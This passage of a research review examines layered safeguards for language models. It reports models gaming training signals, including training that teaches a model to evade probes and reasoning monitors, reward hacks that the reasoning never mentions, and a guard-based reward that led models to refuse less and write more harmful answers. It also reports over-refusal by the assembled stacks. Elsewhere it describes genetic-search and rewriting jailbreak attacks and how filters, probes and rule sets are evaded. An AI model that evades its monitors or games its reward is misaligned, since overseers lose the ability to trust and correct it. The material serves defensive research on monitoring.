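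With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but the model's answers stayed harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A frozen probe encodes where harmful activations lay in the original model, so once training has moved them, a low probe score no longer means that an answer is harmless. Harmfulness fell substantially when the researchers instead trained the probe a little further after every update to the model, using the new activations for the same labelled answers. In a separate honesty experiment with Qwen3-14B, updated probes raised the share of honest answers under pressure from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with several.

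The updated probe kept its own per-layer objective throughout. Its loss came from labelled examples, and only the model's loss came from the probe's score. This may be why the probe remained a useful signal while both it and the model were changing.

After training, the researchers fitted new linear probes and measured their AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. For harmfulness, it was between 0.85 and 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the starting models. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. New probes could detect harmfulness even in models trained against frozen probes, so the information was still in the activations, although the old probe could no longer detect it.

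These AUROC figures come from answers in existing datasets. They show that the trained model still represents harm in text it processes, but not that a probe would catch the harmful answers it still writes. The model behaved more safely, but at most 1% of its responses to harmful requests were explicit refusals. Many others reinterpreted the request as something innocent or were broken text. The probe loss specified only what to avoid. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent.

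Another approach is to have the probe read activations from a copy of the model that training doesn't change. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B to correct its own false claims, using rewards from probes that read the original model's activations as it processed the new model's text. Training could therefore affect the probes' scores only by changing what the model wrote. False claims fell by 58%, but that figure includes the effect of a system that finds doubtful claims, asks the model to correct them and picks the best of 32 corrections. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims by itself. Using the probes to pick the best correction helped slightly, which is modest evidence that their scores remained informative after training.

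However, reading an unchanged model's activations is not enough to prevent evasion. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations, and training with GRPO still produced lies that it missed.

### A second monitor kept out of training

Cundy and Gleave recommend an additional monitor whose verdicts are never used in training, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to satisfy it. If the training monitor's verdicts improve and the held-out monitor's do not, developers have reason to suspect that the model has changed only the evidence the training monitor sees, and not its underlying behavior.

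*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) tested this with Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no safety training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer the less toxic one. In a comparison run, an ordinary text classifier picked the replies instead. The researchers then tested the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted on other examples, and new probes fitted to the trained model.

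| What picked the preferred reply | Toxic replies after training | AUROC of probes used in training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes, averaged | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23% of the replies were toxic. Training on the probes' choices reduced toxicity and left all the probes accurate. The probes were least accurate after the run that didn't use them. Keeping a monitor out of training thus doesn't guarantee that it stays accurate, because training still changes the model it monitors. Wehner and Fritz ran each method only once and describe the results as noisy, so the ranking of the methods could change with more runs.

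Wehner and Fritz also tried adding the probe's score to the loss while training on toxic text. This reduced toxic replies only from 38% to 35%. The probe used in training had an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 without the penalty, while new probes reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz think that training mainly lowered the scores of toxic and harmless text alike, without changing their order.

Such a shift can stop a deployed layer from working without changing its AUROC. Suppose toxic replies score 0.8 and harmless ones 0.2, and the system blocks anything above 0.5. If training lowers the scores to 0.4 and 0.1, the AUROC is still 1, but the layer no longer blocks anything. Developers would have to reset the threshold using newly labelled cases after each round of training.

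All of Wehner and Fritz's probes used the same evidence, the average activation at one layer of the network. The probes' weights differed considerably because each was trained on different examples, but removing the information from that layer would have disabled them all. Google's run shows the same limit for monitoring written reasoning. Even if Google had kept a second monitor of the reasoning out of training, that monitor would have found no mention of 36.4% of the hacks at the end of the run. Google could count those hacks because it also examined the solutions.

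Two monitors can share a weakness through their training examples too. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is answering truthfully. When researchers fit a probe only on contexts where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always the expected one, so the probe may learn to track what is expected. On a model trained with rewards to answer falsely, these probes had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked nearly every case backwards. Probes fitted on a mix of truthful and deceptive contexts reached 1.000. A held-out probe can therefore fail badly even when the model was not trained against it, and a second probe fitted on the same narrow examples would probably fail too.

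Developers can also make a held-out monitor part of the training process by using it to choose which model to release. Suppose one training run in ten produces a model that misbehaves covertly, and the monitor catches 90% of such models with no false alarms. Discarding the flagged models reduces the share of bad ones from 10% to about 1.1%. But the monitor misses every bad model that remains, so it adds no protection against those models after release. This process selects for evading the monitor far more weakly than a reward computed for every answer, but the effect grows if developers keep adjusting the training until the monitor stops flagging models. They would then need another monitor for deployment, preferably one that reads different evidence.

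## What measurements of assembled stacks show

A monitor that developers keep for deployment has to work alongside other layers, and testing each layer separately doesn't show how well they work together. Two studies from 2026 measured whole stacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards around a small chat model, singly and together. Yang measured how many dangerous actions by AI agents get past several layers at once. The layers in both stacks were trained separately or needed no training, so the results show how much redundancy a stack can have without a joint training objective.

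### Three measures of joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- Co-vulnerability compares harmful behaviours, such as writing a phishing email. An attacker looks for a prompt that gets the behaviour past one layer, then searches again for a prompt that gets it past another. If both searches succeed, the behaviour is vulnerable at both layers, even if the prompts differ.
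- Co-failure, as in the formula for the joint miss rate, means that both layers miss the same prompt.
- The residual is the share of behaviours that an attacker can get past the whole assembled stack.

Suppose a filter blocks garbled text and a guard blocks openly harmful requests. An attacker can get past the filter with a fluent request and past the guard with a garbled one, so each layer can be beaten separately for every harmful behaviour. But neither prompt gets past both layers, because each layer blocks the prompt that beats the other. The remaining risk depends on whether the attacker can find another prompt, fluent but disguised, that passes both.

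### Seven safeguards under attack

In the main experiment, the layers protected Vicuna-7B, an open model with weak safety training. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because nobody can measure how often two layers fail together if they hardly ever fail. They repeated the experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily.

Two of the seven safeguards check surface features of the prompt. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the protected model assigns low probability, and a token-anomaly filter detects unusual tokens without using any model. Two more are probes on an early and a middle layer of the protected model. A guard with 8 billion parameters checks both the prompt and the answer. The last two are the refusal-priming system prompt and a vote over four copies of the prompt, each with a tenth of its characters changed. The vote returns an answer from the larger group,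 either refusals or compliant answers. The researchers set the thresholds of the filters and probes to block about 1% of 805 ordinary instructions.

The main attack was a genetic search. It combined fluent framing sentences with a harmful request, kept the combinations that made the model most likely to begin complying, and recombined them over 30 generations. The search took account of the safeguard under attack, covered 100 harmful behaviours, and ran three times against each safeguard. A second attack used a language model that read the protected model's replies and rewrote its prompts.

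| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | Success of the genetic search | Success of the rewriting attack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Vote over altered copies | 65% | 19% | 20% |
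| Guard | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The last column includes the model's own refusals. With no safeguard added, the model refused 8% of the harmless prompts, which are harder than ordinary traffic because they resemble the harmful ones in topic.

The guard cut the genetic search's success from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. But the guard barely helped against the rewriting attack, cutting its success only from 22% to 19%. The rewriting attack got past the guard more often than the genetic search did, even though it tried only about 24 prompts per behaviour, compared with 720. The priming prompt, which did not help against the genetic search, cut the rewriting attack's success to 7%.

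A developer who tested only with the genetic search would have kept the guard and dropped the priming prompt. The likelihood filter's effectiveness depends even more on the attack. It blocked every prompt that ended in a garbled suffix but none of the fluent prompts from the genetic search.

### A control with no safeguards

To find out whether layers shared weaknesses, Alotaibi and Ahmed first measured how consistent the attack's results were. They ran the genetic search three times against the undefended model and compared which behaviours each run elicited. The correlation between two runs (φ) averaged 0.62. Since the model had no added layers, this correlation mostly reflects that some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. A correlation between two safeguards would therefore suggest a shared weakness only if it exceeded 0.62.

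Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard, the correlation in co-vulnerability ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs exceeded the control, but by at most 0.026. The control varied from 0.56 to 0.66 depending on which two runs were compared, and the typical confidence interval for a pair was 0.34 wide. So no pair's correlation could be distinguished from what the attack would produce by succeeding on the same easy behaviours twice. The six pairs that included the guard had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11, because the guard blocked almost everything and left few successes to compare.

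The automated grader was also noisy, so one of the researchers relabelled several hundred of the most doubtful answers by hand. With those labels, no pair exceeded the control.

A correlation near 0.62 still means that the layers were not independent. It is also weak evidence about whether working layers share blind spots, because most of these layers blocked very few prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed showed this by giving every safeguard the same 800 prompts, the final results of eight separate searches. The guard blocked 786 of them, the middle-layer probe blocked 30, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none. The last two had a correlation of exactly 1 on these prompts, because the attacker received the undefended model's answer in either case.

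The middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but none of the 300 that the search had optimised against it. The search had pushed the probe's scores for these prompts into the range of harmless prompts. On Llama-2, the same kind of probe blocked 514 of 800 shared prompts, but this hardly changed which attacks succeeded because the model would have resisted nearly all of the blocked prompts anyway. Karne's monitors likewise caught mostly what the model already refused.

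### Attacks on the whole stack

The researchers then attacked assembled stacks directly and compared the results with a prediction based on the separate attacks on each member. In the prediction, a behaviour counts as breached only if the attacks on every member of the stack succeeded.

| Stack on Vicuna-7B | Breached when attacked directly | Predicted from separate attacks | Breached with the strongest member alone |
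|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 57% | 47% | 65% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and priming prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and vote | 66% | 59% | 65% |

With the guard included, breaches were too rare to show whether the other six layers helped. Without the guard, the stack was breached on 57% of behaviours. That was better than its strongest layer alone (65%) but worse than predicted (47%). None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

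Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the layers, but chance in the search would produce a similar gap even if the layers did nothing. If two separate attacks on the undefended model each had a 74% success rate, and their outcomes had a correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on only 67% of behaviours. This matches the prediction for the two probes, which blocked hardly any attacks. For six attacks on the undefended model, the researchers' estimated spread in difficulty implies that all six would succeed on about 48% of behaviours, close to the predicted 47%. Requiring every attack to succeed therefore makes a stack look safer with each added layer, whether or not that layer works. The gap shows that this method of predicting a stack's performance is unreliable, but not that layers weaken each other when combined.

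An earlier version of the study found a gap in the opposite direction. Based on its separate attacks, 19% of behaviours were expected to get past the six-layer stack, but the direct attack found no prompt that passed all six layers. The two versions used thresholds set on different data. A direct attack can also fail because the search is weak, so a low residual is convincing only if the attack was strong.

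The Llama-2 results show the same pattern at lower rates. Attacks breached the six-layer stack on 6.3% of behaviours, compared with a predicted 1.3% for the stack and 5.3% for its strongest layer alone. With the guard added, none of 300 attempts succeeded. The control was too unstable on this model to compare pairs of layers, because attacks succeeded against the undefended model on only about 15% of behaviours and the correlation between runs ranged from 0.17 to 0.50.

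McKenzie and colleagues showed that attackers can defeat a safeguard pipeline one layer at a time, even when the pipeline stops attacks that were not designed to beat multiple layers.

### Refusals that no layer produces alone

The clearest evidence of interaction comes from harmless prompts. When the researchers tested each of the seven safeguards separately, at least one caused a refusal on 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. The assembled stack refused those 60 and another 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, for a total of 83. The result was the same in all three repetitions and involved no attack, so chance in an attack search cannot explain it. Without the guard, the stack refused 82 prompts, while the remaining safeguards caused refusals on 56 when tested separately.

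The extra refusals arise because two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer. The priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the voting procedure changes the text of the request. Suppose the model answers a harmless question both normally and when primed to refuse. Suppose also that, without priming, it refuses only one of the voting procedure's four altered copies, so the vote favours an answer. Neither safeguard alone causes a refusal, but if the primed model is less willing to answer garbled text, it may refuse three of the four copies, and then the vote favours a refusal.

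If any layer can block a request and each layer's verdict stays the same when the layers are combined, a developer could calculate how many harmless requests the stack would block by testing each layer separately on the same prompts. This doesn't work if a layer changes what the model receives.

The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the source of Karne's hard negatives. The refusal rate predicted from the separate tests was about 90%, already far too high for a usable product. These prompts are harder than ordinary traffic, but the thresholds also transferred poorly. The middle-layer probe blocked 1.8% of the instructions used to set its threshold, but 26% of the harmless prompts in the main test.

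Assembling a stack can also break a layer. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers wrapped four defences around an AI agent's memory. One of them, which reorders retrieved memories, could no longer reach the stored data and failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

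### Rules and judges for agent actions

An agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in a single step. Yang tested layers on 1,119 written examples of agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. Every layer received the same actions, so the study directly measures how often layers fail on the same action.

One layer is a set of 174 rules that search the text of an action for dangerous patterns. The other layers are language models instructed to act as judges, one from OpenAI and three from Anthropic. Each layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or send it to a person for review. The main figures here count a review as a miss, because nobody knows whether a reviewer would have stopped the action.

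| Stack | Dangerous actions missed by every layer, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Value if the misses overlapped completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 | 1.14 |

Any two judges counted as about 1.2 to 1.4 multiplication-equivalent layers, and the rules with one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. The median correlation between two judges' misses was 0.43, compared with 0.01 between the rules' misses and a judge's. The rules with any one judge missed between 7 and 14 actions, fewer than the 19 that all four judges missed together.

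That last comparison depends on how reviews are scored. GPT-5.5 sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review. If a review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5's miss rate drops from 9.8% to 1.4%, and the four judges together miss 5 actions. Each pair of rules and one judge then misses between 2 and 10. The correlations still differ in the same direction, but the four judges no longer do worse than most of those pairs.

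Using judges from different companies helped little. Yang added a DeepSeek judge on two of the three collections of actions, and pairing it with another judge counted as about 1.3 layers. A repeat with fixed model versions gave the same division between rules and judges, although individual miss rates changed a lot. Sonnet 5 missed 95 dangerous actions in the main test, counting reviews as catches, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in the repeat.

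### A better layer that adds nothing

Developers usually report how well a layer performs alone, but a new layer helps the stack only by catching what the other layers miss. Yang measured this by adding one layer to each of the four possible groups of three judges. The last column gives the total number of newly caught actions across the four groups, so one action can count up to four times.

| Layer added to three judges | Its miss rate alone | Missed actions it newly catches |
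|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra pack for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| A fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A short blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's own miss rate by 20%, but the full stack caught no additional actions. Nearly all of the actions the rules newly caught came from one collection, and all four judges had already caught every one of these. A test of the rules alone would have shown a clear improvement, but not that the stack still missed the same actions.

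The pack also shows a weakness in the scale of equivalent layers. In the collection where the pack had the most effect, the rules and GPT-5.5 jointly missed 7 actions before and after the improvement. But the pair's score fell from 1.96 to 1.71, because the rules missed fewer actions on their own and the 7 shared misses became a larger share of the rules' total. A developer trying only to maximise the score would have rejected a harmless improvement.

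A layer's solo performance still matters. The short blocklist uses the same general method as the full rules but misses 85.7% of dangerous actions, so it adds little. A useful extra layer has to be reasonably good at catching harm and also catch cases the others miss. This result rests on only four examples, one of them a single rule pack, so it shows that solo accuracy can mislead but not how often.

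Adding a second layer can lower a system's performance when the false-positive limit stays fixed. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) combined a probe with a separate safety check for requests containing images and text. When the check examined everything the probe had passed, and either could flag a request, the pair did worse than the better monitor alone. Karne's pairs of text monitors also did worse than the better monitor alone under a 1% false-positive limit.

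### How far the results for rules extend

The rules had an advantage on most of the test data because developers had used 300 of the actions to tune them and had patched them after failures on another 630. On the remaining 189 actions, which cover cloud services and other areas outside the rules' main scope, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions, compared with about 6% elsewhere. On these 189 actions, pairs of rules and a judge mostly lost their advantage over pairs of judges. A layer that misses half of the cases catches only about half of its partner's misses, even if the two layers' misses are independent.

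Every layer missed most of the 558 risky computer commands in a collection from another research team. The rules missed 431, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. Pairings of the rules with a judge scored about midway between complete overlap and independence. The correlation in the main results may therefore be low partly because the rules were developed for actions similar to the ones tested there.

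Yang also tried to show that the rules and judges were independent, which requires more than failing to detect a correlation. The test, specified before the judges' verdicts were collected again, required the odds of one layer missing to change by less than a factor of two when the other missed. None of the four pairs passed after correction for multiple tests, and three had too few joint misses to decide either way. All four passed a looser test, but that test could not establish independence because two judges whose misses were clearly correlated also passed it.

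No attacker in this study adapted to the layers. Someone who knew the 174 rules could write a dangerous action that matched none of them, leaving only the judges to stop it. Attacks can evade a layer completely, as in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, where the likelihood filter stopped every garbled suffix but no fluent attack.

### Why the share due to difficulty remains uncertain

The correlation was between 0.33 and 0.60 for Yang's pairs of judges and between 0.49 and 0.65 for Alotaibi and Ahmed's pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard. These similar ranges don't show that the two kinds of layer have equally strong shared weaknesses, because the judges received identical actions, while the safeguards faced separate attacks on the same behaviours.

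Both studies tried to separate difficulty from a weakness that particular layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured a behaviour's difficulty by how often the attack elicited it from the undefended model. Accounting for this reduced the average correlation by 71% on Vicuna and 34% on Llama-2, and by 48% on Vicuna under the rewriting attack. Yang measured an action's difficulty by how often the layers outside a pair missed it. By this measure, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which other layers were included and how reviews were scored.

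The estimates vary because nobody observes difficulty directly. In the earlier example of two layers that each miss 1% of easy cases and 91% of hard ones, difficulty causes all of the excess joint misses. A researcher who doesn't know which cases are hard might group them by whether a third layer of the same kind missed them. The researcher would then attribute only 81% of the excess to difficulty, because the third layer sometimes catches a hard case or misses an easy one. If the third layer's misses were unrelated to difficulty, the estimate would be zero.

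The rules had a similar effect in Yang's calculation. Using only the other two judges to measure difficulty gave an estimate of 62%, and adding the rules lowered it to 48%, because the rules' misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for judges. An estimate can also be too high, because if all the judges share a blind spot, using some of them to measure difficulty counts the blind spot as difficulty. The remaining share is therefore not a measure of shared weakness either.

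Yang also tested whether disguised commands were a weakness the judges shared. Actions that used encoding or similar tricks were less likely than others of similar difficulty to get past two judges at once. Disguise is therefore unlikely to explain the judges' joint misses in these collections, though few disguised actions got past two judges and nobody had optimised the disguises to do so.

### Joint and separate training of the same stack

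Neither study varied how the layers were trained. No published experiment appears to have trained the same safeguard stack once jointly and once layer by layer, so the effect of joint training on redundancy has to be inferred from ensembles, models with several inputs, and partial experiments on safeguards.

"Joint training" can also mean something other than a shared loss, as in an example from robotics. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) reports that two estimators that help a humanoid robot stop safely worked better when trained while the robot's stopping policy was still changing than when trained later on a fixed policy. Each estimator was a separate network, and neither sent gradients to the policy. The paper attributes the instability of later training to the fixed policy producing too few new failures to learn from. The advantage came from the data, and a developer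 could give similar data to safeguards trained separately.

For language models, the closest experiment trains one layer to suit another. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, trained four chat models on the scores of a fixed guard, Llama Guard 2, then tested each model and the guard together. The guard gives each answer a probability t of being unsafe and blocks it if t is at least 0.5. The reward was

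reward = helpfulness + |t − 0.5|

The second term is largest when the guard is certain. The guard is more likely to pass a harmful answer or block a harmless one when the answer is close to the threshold, so the combined system benefits if the model avoids such answers. Harmfulness fell for all four models. For the largest, with 14 billion parameters, the combined system's average harm score fell from 0.14 to 0.03, with no significant change in helpfulness.

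However, the second term does not reward refusing more than giving a harmful answer that the guard will catch. A refusal with t = 0.02 and an openly harmful answer with t = 0.98 both earn 0.48. The model's own refusals could therefore weaken without any penalty from this term, as long as the guard remained in place.

Ball and Haupt also tested a reward that went further, giving the model t − 0.5 if a separate classifier judged the prompt unsafe. The refusal in this example would earn −0.48 and the openly harmful answer +0.48. This was meant to make harmful answers easier for the guard to catch, but harmfulness rose for three of the four models and went from 0.14 to 0.27 for the largest. The models refused less and wrote more explicit harmful answers, some of which the guard missed.

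This is a direct example of a safeguard losing its ability to work alone because training relied on another layer. It is not a full test of joint training, because the guard stayed fixed and only the model learned. The reward also actively punished refusals, whereas an ordinary joint loss would usually just stop encouraging them once the guard caught the case. The harm scores are for the model and guard together, and the model would probably do even worse without the guard.

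## Ways to make layers fail on different cases

Training layers separately avoids the dependence that Ball and Haupt found, but the layers can still miss the same cases. To make the misses differ, developers can vary the random seed, the pretraining, the training examples, the vendor, the evidence that a layer reads, or the training loss. Some of these changes have little effect, and some make the individual layers worse.

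### Seeds and pretraining

The easiest change is to the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much changing the seed helps with reward models, which score answers by how much people would like them. They pretrained T5, an older Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also gave each version a different sample of web text. They then fine-tuned each version five times on the same human preferences, again varying the seed. On ordinary test data, all 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate.

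They used the reward models to pick the best of many candidate summaries. With a single reward model of the largest size, the chosen summary beat the starting model's on 85.3% of prompts, as judged by an even larger reward model. Averaging five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining raised it to 90%. Failures therefore fell by about a seventh with different fine-tuning seeds and about a third with different pretraining.

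Some errors remained even when the ensemble members had different pretraining. When the researchers trained a chat model against the ensemble, about half of its answers were lists, compared with 8% of the answers people had preferred. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and summaries trained for factual accuracy left out numbers. All the members rewarded these patterns. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushed the outputs far from the preference data, where every member extrapolated in the same wrong way. Attacks on safeguards are also unlike most training data, so layers that differ only in their seeds may well fail on them together. Eisenstein and colleagues mention later reward ensembles that use fewer resources by relying on small adapters or averaged weights, but these vary only the fine-tuning.

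### Different examples from the same source

A developer could also give each layer its own training examples. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tried this with probes that judged whether claims were true, using 15 open models from five families. They measured how often both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim, which this report calls co-failure.

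Training the two probes on separate halves of the data left co-failure unchanged. The correlation between their errors fell by 0.04 for probes fitted by logistic regression and did not fall for simpler probes based on class averages. With half as much data, the error rate of the better logistic probe in each pair rose from 18.6% to 21.0%.

This result is not surprising, because two random halves of a dataset contain the same kinds of hard cases and the same shortcuts. Training the layers on examples that differ in kind can make their failures differ much more, as Karne's rewrites under both labels showed.

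### Models from different companies

Guards bought from different vendors may still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

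On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Accuracy had a much larger effect. In the paper's regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. On the larger leaderboard, the effects were closer, at 6.6 points for a shared company and 5 for accuracy.

These figures show that models share misconceptions, but they don't measure how often two models are wrong on the same case. That rate is more useful for safeguards because a guard gives only two verdicts, so two guards that are both wrong always agree. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026), Chen (*When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, 2026), and Gorbett and colleagues report error correlations within and across model families.

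| Study and task | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mix of four benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder exam questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, inferences from short texts | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, class-average probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The correlation is lower across families in every row, but not by much. Co-failure also differed little in Gorbett and colleagues' data, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them for class-average probes, and 8.4% and 8.9% for logistic probes. Some models in the cross-family pairs were less accurate than average, which hides part of the benefit. When the researchers left those models out, the difference was still only about one percentage point for one kind of probe and zero for the other. Individual pairs ranged from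 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by measuring a particular pair than by checking which families its models come from.

The trend may also be getting worse. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. In its simplest form it is

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

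where two models "agree" on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Two layers that each miss 10% of harmful cases would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they miss 5.5% together, they agree on 91%, so their similarity is 0.5. With equal miss rates this is the same number as the correlation ρ. The version that Goel and colleagues used also takes account of the models' probabilities and of which wrong answer each one prefers.

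Researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. A developer who upgrades two guards to better models from two companies can therefore expect fewer misses, but the remaining misses may overlap more.

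### What a large panel adds

Adding many models doesn't remove the overlap. Kohli had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The number of independent votes the panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is their average error correlation. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. No number of judges with that correlation could exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

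Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the figure to 1.93. Some of that drop comes from having seven judges instead of nine, since seven judges as correlated as the original nine would be worth 2.09 votes. The rest comes from the better judges' errors being more alike, which agrees with Goel and colleagues. The items are a difficult test because people often disagree about them. But even where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes.

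Effective votes apply to majority voting, which most safeguard stacks don't use. A veto depends instead on how often every judge is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of Kohli's items, while the best judge alone was wrong on 28.2%. On the scale of equivalent layers, the nine judges count as about 2.6. Similarly, in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A veto can use some of the correct answers that a majority outvotes, but it also causes more false alarms.

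Chen's data suggest that some failures are common to nearly all current models. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that they would all fail on 2.3%. Nine or ten wrong reference answers would be enough to explain the gap, but it still illustrates in practice why pairwise correlations can't give the joint miss rate of a large stack.

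### Different evidence

Layers that read different things are more likely to fail on different cases. In Yang's stacks of agent safeguards, a rule layer's misses were almost uncorrelated with those of language-model judges. At Anthropic, averaging the outputs of a probe and a guard helped more than averaging those of two guards.

Gorbett and colleagues' results complicate this. They compared pairs of models that answered in text with pairs of probes on the same models' activations, with both set to accept the same number of claims. They used the earlier identity to split co-failure into the part expected from independent errors and the part due to correlation.

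| What both members of the pair read | Co-failure | Part expected from independent errors | Part due to correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's text answer | 13.3% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| The model's activations, with class-average probes | 9.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |

The probes shared fewer errors almost entirely because they made fewer errors overall. The correlation between their errors was 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 for text answers. The probes also had labelled training data while the text answers did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading activations.

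These results don't contradict Anthropic's, because both layers in each pair read the same kind of evidence, whereas Anthropic's gain came from pairing a layer that reads text with one that reads activations. Switching every layer from text to activations may improve accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect the layers to make different errors from each other. Even a mixed pair can share a weakness with the model it protects, since Karne's probes missed many of the softly worded requests that the model answered.

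Layers that use methods with different names may still fail on the same cases. Researchers proposed unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but Goel and colleagues cite a finding by Łucki and colleagues that the two work in much the same way.

### Rewarding disagreement in the loss

Instead of hoping that layers will differ, a developer can build the aim into the training loss. An old method for ensembles, negative correlation learning, gives member j the loss

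(fⱼ − y)² + λ (fⱼ − f̄) × Σ (fᵢ − f̄)

where the sum covers all the other members, f̄ is the average output, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term is positive when a member departs from the average in the same direction as the others taken together, and negative when it departs in the opposite direction. Because all departures from an average add up to zero, the term always equals −λ(fⱼ − f̄)². The penalty is therefore a reward for being far from the average. Averaged over the members, the loss becomes

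mean individual loss − λ × diversity = (1 − λ) × mean individual loss + λ × joint loss

Webb and colleagues and Jeffares and colleagues both studied this mixture, with λ as the weight on joint training. For squared error, rewarding disagreement is the same as moving towards joint training.

*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested four such penalties in 574 ensembles of image classifiers. One of them is the mixture above, with cross-entropy in place of squared error. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the runs with small networks. With large networks, it worsened 61% of the runs and did not significantly change another 29%. On ImageNet, three medium-sized networks classified 71.5% of images correctly when trained independently, 71.1% with a joint weight of 0.5, and 70.2% with 0.9. Discouraging disagreement did no harm in 74% of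 the large-network runs.

Large networks are usually right and confident, and a member that is right and confident can't disagree with the others without making the average prediction worse. In regression, one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, but a probability can't go above 1. If two members both give the correct label a probability of 0.99, one can move far from the other only by lowering its probability, say to 0.69. The average then falls to 0.84, and the other member can rise by only 0.01, which is too little to make up the loss. Small networks are unsure or wrong more often, so disagreement can help them in more cases.

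A penalty would do less damage if it affected only the cases that members get wrong, but that would require knowing in advance which test cases those are. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which the penalty had increased disagreement most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

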